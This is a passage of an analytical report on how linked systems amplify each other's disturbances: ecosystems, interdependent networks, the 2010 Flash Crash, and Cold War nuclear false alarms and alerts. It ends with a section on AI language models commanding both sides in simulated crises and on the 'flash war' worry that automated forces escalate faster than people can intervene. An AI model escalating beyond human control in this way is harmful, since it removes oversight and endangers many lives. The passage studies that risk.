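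Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, kept the interaction strengths random and found that the signs of the two effects within each pair of species greatly affect stability. A predator and its prey have effects of opposite sign on each other. More rabbits feed more foxes, and more foxes leave fewer rabbits, so the pair forms a correcting loop. If two species both help or both harm each other, the effects have the same sign and the loop is reinforcing.

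For s = 0.3 and C = 0.1, with strengths drawn from a bell curve, their formulas give these limits:

| Effects within each linked pair | Largest stable system |
|---|---|
| Opposite signs | about 840 parts |
| Random signs | about 110 parts |
| Same sign, half the pairs helping and half harming | about 41 parts |
| All positive | about 42 parts |

Raushenbakh's alert systems belong in the last row because each raises its alert level when another does. The effects on each system therefore add up instead of cancelling, as in the example with five systems, so May's square root overstates the stability of a group of states that alarm one another.

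Allesina and Tang also found that, with s held fixed, a predator-prey system with many weak links and a few strong ones is less stable than one whose links are of similar strength. This contradicts the common belief that weak links make food webs more stable. If all the links were equally strong, Allesina and Tang's formula would set no limit on size. In simulations with slightly weaker links, realistic food-web structure cut the largest stable system from about 1,200 species to between 460 and 1,130, depending on the food-web model.

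Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, replaces the statistics of random systems with a test for one particular system. For each pair of parts, the test averages their effects on each other, including the signs. If A raises B by 5 and B lowers A by 5, the average is zero and the link cannot cause instability, however strong it is. The whole system is stable if these averages, taken together, are too weak to overcome the self-damping of its least damped part. Thorne presents this as an extension of May's result, which then describes how such tests typically fail in systems without structure. This reading seems right. Size alone doesn't make a system unstable, but each added part brings new links, and someone has to know what kind they are to judge whether the system is stable.

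### Networks that depend on each other

The parts in May's model influence one another, but each can work alone. The danger is different when one system can't function without another. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need electricity from the stations.

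In their model, each node in network A is paired with one node in network B. A node works only if its partner works and it is connected to the main cluster of its own network. The cascade begins when some nodes in A fail at random, which disables their partners in B. The failures in A also cut other nodes there off from the main cluster, which disables them and their partners. The losses in B then cut off more nodes in B, which disables their partners in A, and the failures go back and forth until no more nodes are cut off.

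Let p be the share of nodes that survive the first failure, m the average number of links per node and P the share still working at the end. If the links are random, a single network ends at

P = p(1 − e^(−mP))

and two dependent networks end at

P = p(1 − e^(−mP))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working cluster. For the dependent pair, this chance is squared because a node and its partner must both be connected. The table gives the results for an average of four links per node.

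| Nodes that fail at first | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

As the initial failure grows, the single network shrinks gradually to nothing, but the dependent pair loses its last 37 per cent when the failure grows by just one percentage point. This happens because a node in the pair works only if both it and its partner have a link to the working cluster, which squares the probability. When the cluster is so small that a node has only a 10 per cent chance of a link to it, the chance that both partners have one is 1 per cent. A small cluster can therefore survive in a single network but not in a dependent pair.

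Just past the limit, the collapse happens in many small stages. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that the number of stages scales as one over the square root of the distance past the limit, so a failure four times closer to the limit takes about twice as many stages. This could give operators time to act, but it could also mislead them, because each stage in the middle of the cascade does so little damage that the worst may seem to be over.

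The study also found that networks with a few highly connected hubs withstand random failures well on their own but become more fragile than uniform networks when they depend on each other. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

Later work narrowed the result. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed that weaker dependence makes the collapse gradual again, in a paper that *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites. The equations above show why. If only a share q of the nodes in each network have a partner, and the first failure removes the same share of both networks, then

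P = p(1 − e^(−mP))(1 − q + q(1 − e^(−mP)))

In this version the sudden drop disappears once q is a third or less. With q at 30 per cent and four links per node, the networks shrink steadily until about 64 per cent of the nodes have failed. Backup batteries and manual controls, which let a node work for a while without its partner, might therefore prevent a sudden collapse rather than only delay it.

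The threshold for collapse is also perfectly sharp only in infinitely large networks. In a small network, the point of collapse varies by chance. The model leaves out repair and overloaded lines. It supports the general claim that mutual dependence can hide how close a system is to collapse, but the figure of 39 per cent is little guide to any real grid. Hostile command systems seldom need each other to function, so the model applies mainly to the power and communication networks that each side's command system relies on.

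### Rival headquarters as coupled clocks

Other models treat command systems as cycles that can run ahead of or behind one another. US Air Force colonel John Boyd described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and advised commanders to stay ahead of the enemy's loop. Researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and their colleagues expressed this advice in equations that physicists use for coupled oscillators.

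In Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, each decision-maker resembles the hand of a clock. The hand has a natural speed, and links to colleagues pull it towards their positions. Links to the enemy pull it towards a position some chosen angle ahead of the enemy's. Suppose each side, Blue and Red, is united enough to count as a single hand. Let L be Blue's lead over Red, d the difference in their natural speeds, r the strength with which each reacts to the other, and b and c the leads that Blue and Red want. Then

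L′ = d − r[sin(L − b) + sin(L + c)]

and for b + c of up to 180 degrees, the lead can settle at a fixed value only if

|d| ≤ 2r cos((b + c)/2)

If both sides want to be a quarter of a turn ahead, b + c is 180 degrees and the cosine is zero. Any difference in speed then prevents a steady lead, although neither side's aim is extreme. If only Blue wants to lead, it can aim much further ahead. For the values used to check the program in *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues, 2020), the formula and the paper's simulation of the full networks both give a limit of 171 degrees.

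Zuparic and colleagues then added a third party, Green, to make the Blue-Green-Red model. Each party has 21 decision-makers. Blue is a military hierarchy, Red is a loosely organised insurgency, and Green is a close-knit society that does not try to get ahead of anyone. Blue deals with Green's leaders, and Red deals with Green's ordinary members.

At one setting of the links between the parties, all three keep a steady order until Blue aims to be about 107 degrees ahead of Red. By the formula above, Blue and Red alone would have stayed locked up to about 162 degrees at this setting. Between 107 and 156 degrees, the timing never settles. In the study's example from this range, Blue and Red stay locked while Green drifts back and forth relative to both. Above 156 degrees, the timing becomes steady again, but Blue is behind Green, even though Green never tried to lead. The range in which Blue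 leads both others and Green leads Red is very narrow.

The practical prediction is that a party that tries too hard to outpace its rival can lose the initiative to a bystander. Stronger links between the parties make this less likely, because the timing always settled once the links were strong enough. But steady timing doesn't rule out escalation, since two headquarters could escalate in perfect step, and the Blue-Green-Red model has no alert levels that could rise. Ahern and colleagues add combat by making a side's weapons more effective when its decisions are ahead, but their model describes a battle already under way.

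Neither team has fitted its model to a real crisis. Zuparic and colleagues call their networks "simplified caricatures" and hope that others may eventually measure the parameters in real organisations. Until then, analysts can use the models to identify what to look for, but not to estimate how likely it is.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets provide better measurements because exchanges record every trade. In the Flash Crash, programs from many separate firms traded in one market. The two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, released their findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). The figures below come from the official summary reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

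The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, then worth about $50,000. Traders were already nervous about European debt. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion early that morning.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
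| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000; the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders exchange over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadies and recovers |
| About 2:45 | Many firms' programs for trading individual shares pause or withdraw |
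| By about 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal levels |

The fund set its program to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The fund had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a similar order. This time it took 20 minutes, because the program sold faster as volume rose, and its own sales added to the volume. On its own, this feedback is weak, with a gain of 0.09. But if each contract the program sold had led to eleven trades as fast traders passed it around, the loop gain would have been 0.09 × 11 = 0.99. Nobody has measured the actual number of trades per contract, and much of the volume came from other sources.

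The second stage affected individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was going on. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but when many firms paused at once, some shares had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of minutes earlier, some at a penny or $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

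### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, using records that included the buyers' and sellers' account numbers. They classified 16 of the 15,422 accounts active on 6 May as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 seldom held more than about 4,000 contracts in either direction. According to the official report, long-term sellers sold 30,000 more contracts during the fall than long-term buyers bought, which is more than seven times that level.

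Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In ordinary trading, these firms often buy or sell the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moves, which pushes it slightly further. They did the same on 6 May, when most of the pressure was in one direction. Statistical tests showed almost no change in how their holdings responded to prices while the market was falling. This is close to the situation Raushenbakh imagined, because programs following their usual rules produced a result they did not produce on other days. However, other researchers can't check the analysis, because the data are confidential and the CFTC later closed academic access to them.

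### The dispute over causes

The official report treated the fund's sale as the trigger. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with helping to cause the crash by placing deceptive orders. The economist Eric Aldrich and two colleagues thought Sarao was most likely not responsible, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016).

*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers what it calls suggestive evidence that traders had stopped evening out prices between trading venues by buying where a price was low and selling where it was high. INSEAD Knowledge, describing the same research, reports that the shares for which this activity broke down first were also the first to crash. If this is right, the crash came partly from the loss of a link between markets that had provided correcting feedback.

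A study cited in *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) estimated that at the peak of the crash, earlier trades had triggered 95 per cent of the trading. In a simple model where trades trigger other trades, this corresponds to a loop gain of 0.95, so each trade with an outside cause would lead to 20 trades in total, including itself. The estimate may be too high, since trades that respond to the same news can look as if they triggered one another.

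These accounts disagree mostly about what started the fall, and several of them can be true together. The evidence that interacting programs amplified the fall is stronger than the evidence for any single trigger, but it does not extend to every sudden price drop. Much smaller crashes, usually in one share, are common, and *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) points out that if a single large trade accounts for such a crash, no feedback between programs is needed to explain it.

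### When safety devices withdraw together

The second stage of the 2010 crash resembled the Iberian blackout of April 2025. Each program that stopped trading to protect its owner left fewer buyers to halt the fall in prices, just as each relay that disconnected a power plant raised the voltage for the remaining plants.

Such withdrawals spread when each one lowers the price enough to reach the next firm's limit. Suppose 20 firms are buying the same share, and each stops when the price has fallen by its own limit. The limits are 5 per cent, 5.5 per cent, 6 per cent and so on, and each withdrawal lowers the price by half a percentage point. A fall of 4.9 per cent causes no withdrawals. A fall of 5 per cent makes the first firm withdraw, which takes the price to the second firm's limit, and this continues until all 20 have withdrawn and the price is down 15 per cent. If the limits were 0.6 points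 apart, the same 5 per cent fall would make only the first firm withdraw.

Each firm can defend its own limit as prudent, but the outcome depends on the spacing between the limits, which no firm chooses.

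## What the record of nuclear alerts shows

Markets and power grids fail often enough for investigators to learn from the failures. No two nuclear command systems have ever driven each other into war, so the evidence about them comes from alerts that did not lead to war. The main questions about each alert are whether one side's routine precautions led the other side to take its own, and how far this back-and-forth went.

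### The case for a single system

Bracken argued that an army can sacrifice a division and fight on, so its other units don't have to react to every threat. In a nuclear force, one enemy submarine near the coast might destroy many of the bombers or kill the national leadership. Each superpower therefore connected its own warning sensors closely to its weapons and planned its reactions in advance. Bracken called this "tight coupling" and considered it the greatest change in nuclear forces in 25 years. The sensors also coupled the two superpowers' forces to each other, because each side could detect the other's alerts almost at once.

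This is why he is concerned about high states of alert, which remove many of the usual checks. In this report's terms, the loop gain rises with the alert level, so a pair of systems can be stable after a small disturbance and unstable after a large one. If the loop gain is 0.2 in peacetime, a thousand false alarms can die out without revealing that the gain would be 1.2 with both sides on high alert.

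*Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* (Steinbruner, 1986) explained why governments would remove checks on their weapons just when they need them. In peacetime, governments mainly aim for "negative control", which means preventing unauthorised use. "Positive control" means ensuring that forces can receive and carry out an authorised order, even under attack. Steinbruner reported estimates that 1 to 5 per cent of either superpower's arsenal could disable the other's command system, so a government that kept all its peacetime restrictions in a crisis would risk losing the ability to respond. Formal alert procedures cover only part of the shift from negative to positive control. The rest depends on many local commanders reacting to their own circumstances, and nobody can fully predict the effect.

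Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, likewise treated the two forces as one interacting system. He thought this system probably had enough human checks to absorb one error or even a few in calm times, but that officers would be less ready to blame a warning on the computer during great tension or a conventional war.

All three arguments rest on how the organisations were built. None of the three authors measured how strongly either side responded to the other.

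### The comparison with 1914

Bracken's main historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. The European powers had spent a decade preparing interlocking mobilisation plans, which worked as intended in the summer of 1914. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany and France followed on 1 August. Each general staff feared that a rival who mobilised first would have a decisive advantage. 1914 is a better parallel to Raushenbakh's argument than any false alarm because no equipment failed and nobody misread a signal.

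The parallel is weaker in other respects. Germany's plan sent troops into neighbouring countries almost as soon as mobilisation began, so mobilising meant starting a war, whereas a bomber crew that starts its engines can switch them off again. Historians also disagree about whether the governments of 1914 lost control at all. Fritz Fischer and others argued that German leaders wanted war or knowingly risked it. If so, mobilisation carried out a decision more than it forced one. The example shows that alerts can interlock without any malfunction, but not how likely this is between nuclear forces.

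### Six alerts

The table gives the main Cold War cases that bear on the argument.

| Date | What one side did | Known response from the other |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 1962 | US forces went on high alert over Soviet missiles in Cuba | Soviet forces were on alert for almost exactly the same period |
| October 1973 | US forces went on alert during the Middle East war | No matching nuclear alert |
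| April 1978 | Soviet submarines approached the US coast, and the US dispersed bombers | The submarines moved away |
| November 1979 | US fighters took off after a false alarm | A diplomatic protest, but no known alert |
| June 1980 | US bomber crews started their engines after a false alarm | No rise in readiness that US officials could detect |
| November 1983 | NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons | Unusual Soviet reconnaissance and some higher readiness |

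The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 comes closest to a mutual alert. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, count 30 days of high US alert from 22 October, with Soviet forces on alert for virtually the same 30 days. A closed loop would produce this overlap, but both governments were also reacting to the same dispute and may have stood down together because they had settled it.

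A clearer case came during the Cuban missile crisis, when a US reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace without any senior official intending it. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane, and American fighters took off to protect it, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. Each side's routine response brought out the other's forces, and the exchange ended when the plane flew home. Steinbruner adds that the US Navy hunted Soviet submarines under its own standing rules, and that the committee managing the crisis for the president did not know about this in advance. Air units in the southern United States had also begun preparing well before the leaders in Washington did. The American press noticed these preparations, so Soviet intelligence probably did too.

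In 1973 the United States raised its alert level solely as a diplomatic signal to Moscow. The officials who ordered the alert expected to keep it secret from the public, and Steinbruner takes this as proof of how little they understood what they were ordering. He calls the episode a one-sided crisis as far as nuclear weapons were concerned. The American alert was visible and came at a tense moment, but it did not set off a Soviet one.

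The submarine episode of April 1978 looks like correcting feedback. According to Bracken, the United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases to "let the Soviets know that we know" where the submarines were. The dispersal of the bombers may not have caused the submarines to leave, since they may have been due to go anyway.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, simulated data from a test reached the live warning displays at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and appeared to show a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off from three bases, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. According to Bracken, American missile and submarine bases switched automatically to a higher level of alert. The alarm lasted six minutes.

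Five days later, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, leaves open whether Soviet sensors had detected the American alert. Newspapers had already reported it, so Brezhnev could have learned of it from them. The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, objected to this tone and warned of complacency, since such alerts were "not a rare occurrence".

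The false alarm of 3 June 1980 shows how tightly coupled the systems within one side were. A faulty chip in a communications computer at NORAD put random numbers into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had standing instructions to alert its crews at any sign of a missile attack, so the crews of about a hundred B-52 bombers started their engines.

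According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of two senators who investigated the incident, officers soon decided that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a "threat assessment conference" to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But calling the conference also triggered other procedures, which extended the alert. In Hawaii, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

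The coupling between the two sides looks much weaker. Borning reports that Pentagon officials saw no rise in Soviet readiness, which is the most direct evidence against a mutually reinforcing alert. Soviet officers may have seen the American activity and ignored it, which would indicate a low gain, but they may also have missed it, since the main alert lasted little more than three minutes, or taken precautions that American sensors could not detect. An assistant secretary of defense declined to answer when reporters asked whether another false alarm could lead to a chain of responses.

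Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, and their figures support the view that the warning system mostly responded to things other than Soviet alerts. They list only four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980. Two followed the computer errors described above. Another began when a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* probably describes the same incident. In it, a White House military aide was told of a launch off Oregon and wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". Only the conference of 15 March 1980 involved Soviet forces, which had fired four missiles from submarines in training.

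After the June alarms, the Strategic Air Command began requiring the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. This reduced the gain for one kind of false alarm without slowing the response to a real attack much.

### The dispute over Able Archer

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise that practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It took place at a time of severe tension, two months after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. An American intelligence advisory board reviewed the episode in 1990 and concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive obtained the board's top-secret report after 12 years of trying, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new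 light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* reports that the board called the Soviet reaction "unprecedented" and counted 36 reconnaissance flights, significantly more than in earlier years.

Other historians, including Vojtech Mastny and Simon Miles, doubt that there was a serious war scare. They found little sign in Warsaw Pact records that Soviet leaders expected an attack under cover of the exercise. The two views differ partly because these historians are mainly asking what Soviet leaders believed, while the flights and alerts are evidence of what Soviet forces did. Forces can follow a routine for watching a large exercise even if their leaders are not afraid.

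During NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise, Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe, learned of unusual Soviet military activity and advised against raising the American alert level. His advice matters for stability because Soviet forces had responded to NATO, but NATO did not respond to them, so no feedback loop formed between the two sides. No rule required Perroots to give this advice, and another officer might have advised the opposite.

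### The Soviet command system

Bracken and Borning knew little about how the Soviet system worked. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) fills much of this gap. It draws mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because hardly any documents on the accidents are available.

Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. They thought enough of their missiles would survive an attack, and their radars would have detected it too late for a careful decision. In peacetime, the weapons could not physically carry out a launch order. If a warning seemed real, the leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels for a later launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Unlike the United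 States, the Soviet Union did not keep nuclear-armed bombers on alert.

A system built this way responds weakly to warning signs, so the quick American reactions of 1979 and 1980 were less dangerous than they would have been against an opponent who reacted just as fast.

The known Soviet false alarms fit this description. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar station in the Far East ran a training program during a senior party official's visit and did not tell headquarters. The resulting alarm showed missiles coming from China and reached the General Staff. Officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody started the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Of the about thirty command centres that received it, only one obeyed, and the others recognised that it was a mistake.

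In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported several missiles from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a surprise attack unlikely and partly because a real one would involve more missiles. Podvig finds no evidence that the higher command centres were about to treat the alarm as real. Even if they had treated it as real, they would at most have issued the preliminary command. Podvig also doubts the story that President Yeltsin used his "nuclear suitcase" after a Norwegian research rocket triggered an alarm in January 1995. There is some evidence that officials showed him the next day how it worked.

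Soviet officers often dismissed alarms because they knew their equipment was unreliable. This protected them from overreacting, but it also means better sensors could make the combined system less stable, because officers have more reason to believe a false alarm when false alarms are rare.

Soviet leaders never explained their launch procedures to the United States, and American analysts interpreted the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability. This model mismatch led the United States to see the Soviet Union as more dangerous than it was.

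Soviet gain may not have stayed low. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began preparing its forces to launch while an attack was still under way, though only after the first explosions. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the government added data on a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks these provisions may be meant partly to keep opponents uncertain, but a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

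### Borning's reply

Borning questions the reassuring record because, as far as is publicly known, the two command systems have never been "tested" while both were on high alert. The 30-day crisis in 1962 did not test these systems because, as Steinbruner points out, neither side had fully developed its command system by then.

Even if it counts, one test shows very little. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the record at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is

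1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Barrett and colleagues apply this kind of test to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and get an upper limit of about 8 per cent on the annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war. For a single crisis, *n* is 1 and the limit is 95 per cent. Peacetime alarms can't be added to the count if the gain changes when both sides go on alert.

Borning is right that a calm record in peacetime doesn't prove stability in a crisis, but the lack of tests doesn't prove instability either. There is also some evidence that people become more careful when the danger seems real. Bracken (2019) recalls in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* that launch on warning was one of the first options that players gave up in the crisis games he took part in. In a large American war game in 1983, players including the defense secretary dropped it immediately. But players in a game know that the missiles aren't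 real, and they don't have to act on an ambiguous radar signal.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Sennott's calculation of how often false alarms overlap can be reproduced in one line. If alarms arrive at random at a rate of *r* a year and each takes a time *t* to resolve, the chance that another arrives while one is open is about *rt*. Multiplying this by the number of alarms gives *r*²*t* overlaps a year, so the expected time between overlaps is

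1 / (r²t)

With *r* = 144 and *t* = 3.5 minutes, or 0.00000666 years, this gives Sennott's figure of about seven years. Because the alarm rate is squared, doubling the number of alarms makes overlaps four times as frequent.

Because the formula squares the number of alarms, using an average also understates the risk. Sennott averaged yearly counts that, according to Barrett and colleagues, ranged from 43 to 255 between 1977 and 1983. Applying the formula to each year separately predicts about 1.4 overlaps from 1977 to 1984, compared with 1.1 from the average rate. At least one overlap therefore probably occurred in those years without causing a war.

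A crisis would change the result much more. If alarms became ten times as frequent, two would overlap about every 26 days, so a crisis as long as the one in 1962 would probably include an overlap. Sennott's model doesn't include this effect because it describes a single country's warning system, and nothing the other side does can change *r*.

*Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System* (Bereanu, 1983) models how the arms race turns two opposed arsenals into one stockpile that can set itself off at random. The trigger is an error in the complex software of the early-warning systems. Such an error is much more likely to lead to war when missiles are faster or closer to their targets. Bereanu gives conditions under which self-activation eventually occurs with probability 1.

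Any constant yearly risk leads to that conclusion. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding a war falls to half after 69 years and keeps falling toward zero. But if the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every ten years, the chance of a war ever happening would be only about 14 per cent. War is therefore certain in the long run unless the risk falls fast enough. The two sides in Bereanu's model interact through a slow arms race, but the war itself begins with a random error, not with one side raising its alert in response to the other's.

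The most detailed model, by Barrett and colleagues, is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure. In the model, a false alarm leads to war only if it looks serious enough to reach the national leaders and they decide to launch before they learn that it is false. The model multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen (joined by AND) and adds the rates of alternative routes to war (joined by OR). The researchers drew random values for the uncertain numbers 10,000 times to get a range of results.

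| Assumption | Average yearly risk of inadvertent war | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The wide ranges are appropriate because some of the inputs rest on almost no data. Barrett and colleagues estimate how likely leaders are to launch after a serious false alarm by treating every probability as equally likely at first, then adjusting for what has happened. After *n* cases without a launch, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). They know of only one case in which leaders explicitly considered a response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. That case alone would give an estimate of one in three. If Podvig is right that leaders never considered a response then, *n* is zero and the estimate rises to one in two. Removing a frightening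 incident raises the estimate because the incident ended without a launch. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness of their approach is most obvious here.

The fault tree also leaves out the interaction that Bracken and Borning worried about. It adds the two countries' false alarms together, but an alarm in one country never raises the other's alert level. The chance of a crisis is a fixed input, about 2 per cent a year in the most likely case, and no event in the model can start or worsen one.

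A rough calculation shows why this omission matters. Let *q* be the chance that one side answers each step up by the other with a step of its own. In Raushenbakh's table, going from the first precaution to war takes ten such replies in a row, which has probability *q*¹⁰.

| Chance of each reply | Chance that one first step leads to war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | about 1 in 1,000 |
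| 70% | about 1 in 35 |
| 90% | about 1 in 3 |

Even if each of the 1,152 American alarms from 1977 to 1984 had produced a visible first step, the absence of war would show only that *q* was below about 55 per cent in peacetime. Most of those alarms produced nothing visible, so the actual upper limit is higher. If *q* rose from 50 to 90 per cent in a crisis, war would be several hundred times as likely after each first step, and nobody could predict that rise from peacetime statistics.

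### More than two nuclear states

The Cold War models have two sides, but nine states now have nuclear weapons. In a later paper, Bracken adds five countries that host American weapons and others, such as Japan and Australia, that provide warning, intelligence or missile defence. On this count, at least eighteen countries take part in nuclear command or closely related work. He calls the way these national systems watch, alert and probe one another "system dynamics", and says it has received little attention.

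Some of the links Bracken describes did not matter much between two superpowers. A state with good satellites can pass what it sees to an ally, which can then react to events that the ally's own sensors would have missed. Governments can create such a link during a crisis, so even a correct map of who reacts to whom may soon be out of date. A third party can also attack a command system through its computer networks and leave the victim to blame its main rival. The newer nuclear states have not been through the early crises in which, Bracken argues, the superpowers learned how their own forces behaved.

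In the earlier calculation for identical systems, the limit on how strongly each can respond to the others falls from 1 for two systems to 1/8 for nine. This overstates the problem for today's nuclear states, since France doesn't go on alert when Britain does. Many of the links also run mainly in one direction. China may respond to American forces, India to China's and Pakistan to India's, but the United States has little reason to raise its nuclear alert level when Pakistan does. A disturbance could grow along such a chain, as it does along a line of cars, without returning to its source.

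Podvig judges that US–Russian hostility is greater than at any time since 1962, and he lists China's nuclear build-up and North Korea's new relationship with Russia among the complications. But he sees some evidence that the risk of escalation over Ukraine has made all parties more cautious.

Bracken offers a framework for studying these interactions but does not measure them. He suggests stress-testing command systems, as regulators do with banks, and simulating how each state's launch procedures respond to the others' preparations. Paul Davis at the RAND Corporation used this approach to study the superpowers in the 1980s. Simulating all nine nuclear states would require decision rules for each, most of which are secret.

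## What happens when AI systems make the decisions on both sides

Researchers can simulate a crisis by describing it to two language models, AI programs trained on large amounts of text, and putting one in charge of each side. They can rerun the simulation as often as they like with the same models and one condition changed, which nobody can do with the Cuban missile crisis and its officers. These experiments are relevant to a worry about automated forces that is older than language models.

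### The flash-war claim

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, is director of studies at the Center for a New American Security. He has warned of a "flash war", in which automated forces on opposing sides escalate faster than people can intervene. In a 2018 article for Foreign Policy, he compared this to flash crashes in financial markets. An exchange can halt trading when prices move too fast, as in May 2010, but battlefields have no such mechanism. He raised the idea again in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

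According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for human control. Competition could push each side to hand decisions to machines even if both see the danger, and people might then find a war harder to control and to end. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* attributes the flash-war view to others, and also describes a slower danger, that defence planners will rely on brittle recommendations from systems they can't inspect.

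The claim combines speed with amplification, and the market comparison supports the speed part better than the amplification part. Speed alone doesn't make a reinforcing loop unstable, and two very fast systems with a loop gain of 0.5 would settle quickly. A flash war therefore needs rival forces that both act quickly and answer each move with a larger one.

In a 2019 paper, Michael Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that well-used automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis, though they also warned about machine speed and excessive trust in software. If a program shortened the assessment of an alarm by three minutes, a president would have three more minutes to decide, provided that nobody used the saved time to launch sooner. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) mentions another possible benefit,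 helping leaders see a crisis from the opponent's position. Both arguments concern software that informs a person, so they are less reassuring about software that acts on its own.

### Reaction or a taste for force

If two AI systems end up at war, they may have driven each other there, or one of them may have been inclined to fight from the start. Suppose a model's activity is

x = s + ky

where y is the opponent's activity, s is what the model does when the opponent does nothing, and k is the model's gain. Against a copy of itself, with k below 1, the model settles at s / (1 − k).

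| Model | s | k | Activity against a copy | Activity against a passive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Reactive | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 |

Researchers can distinguish these two models by playing each against a passive opponent, but not by playing each against a copy of itself. Testing each model alone would therefore identify the forceful one but miss the reactive one.

*SODE* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind in games of cooperation, subtracting a model's rate of cooperation with extortionate partners from its rate with generous ones. None of the language-model war games described here appears to include a matching run against a passive opponent, so the evidence on this point is indirect.

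### Payne's nuclear crises

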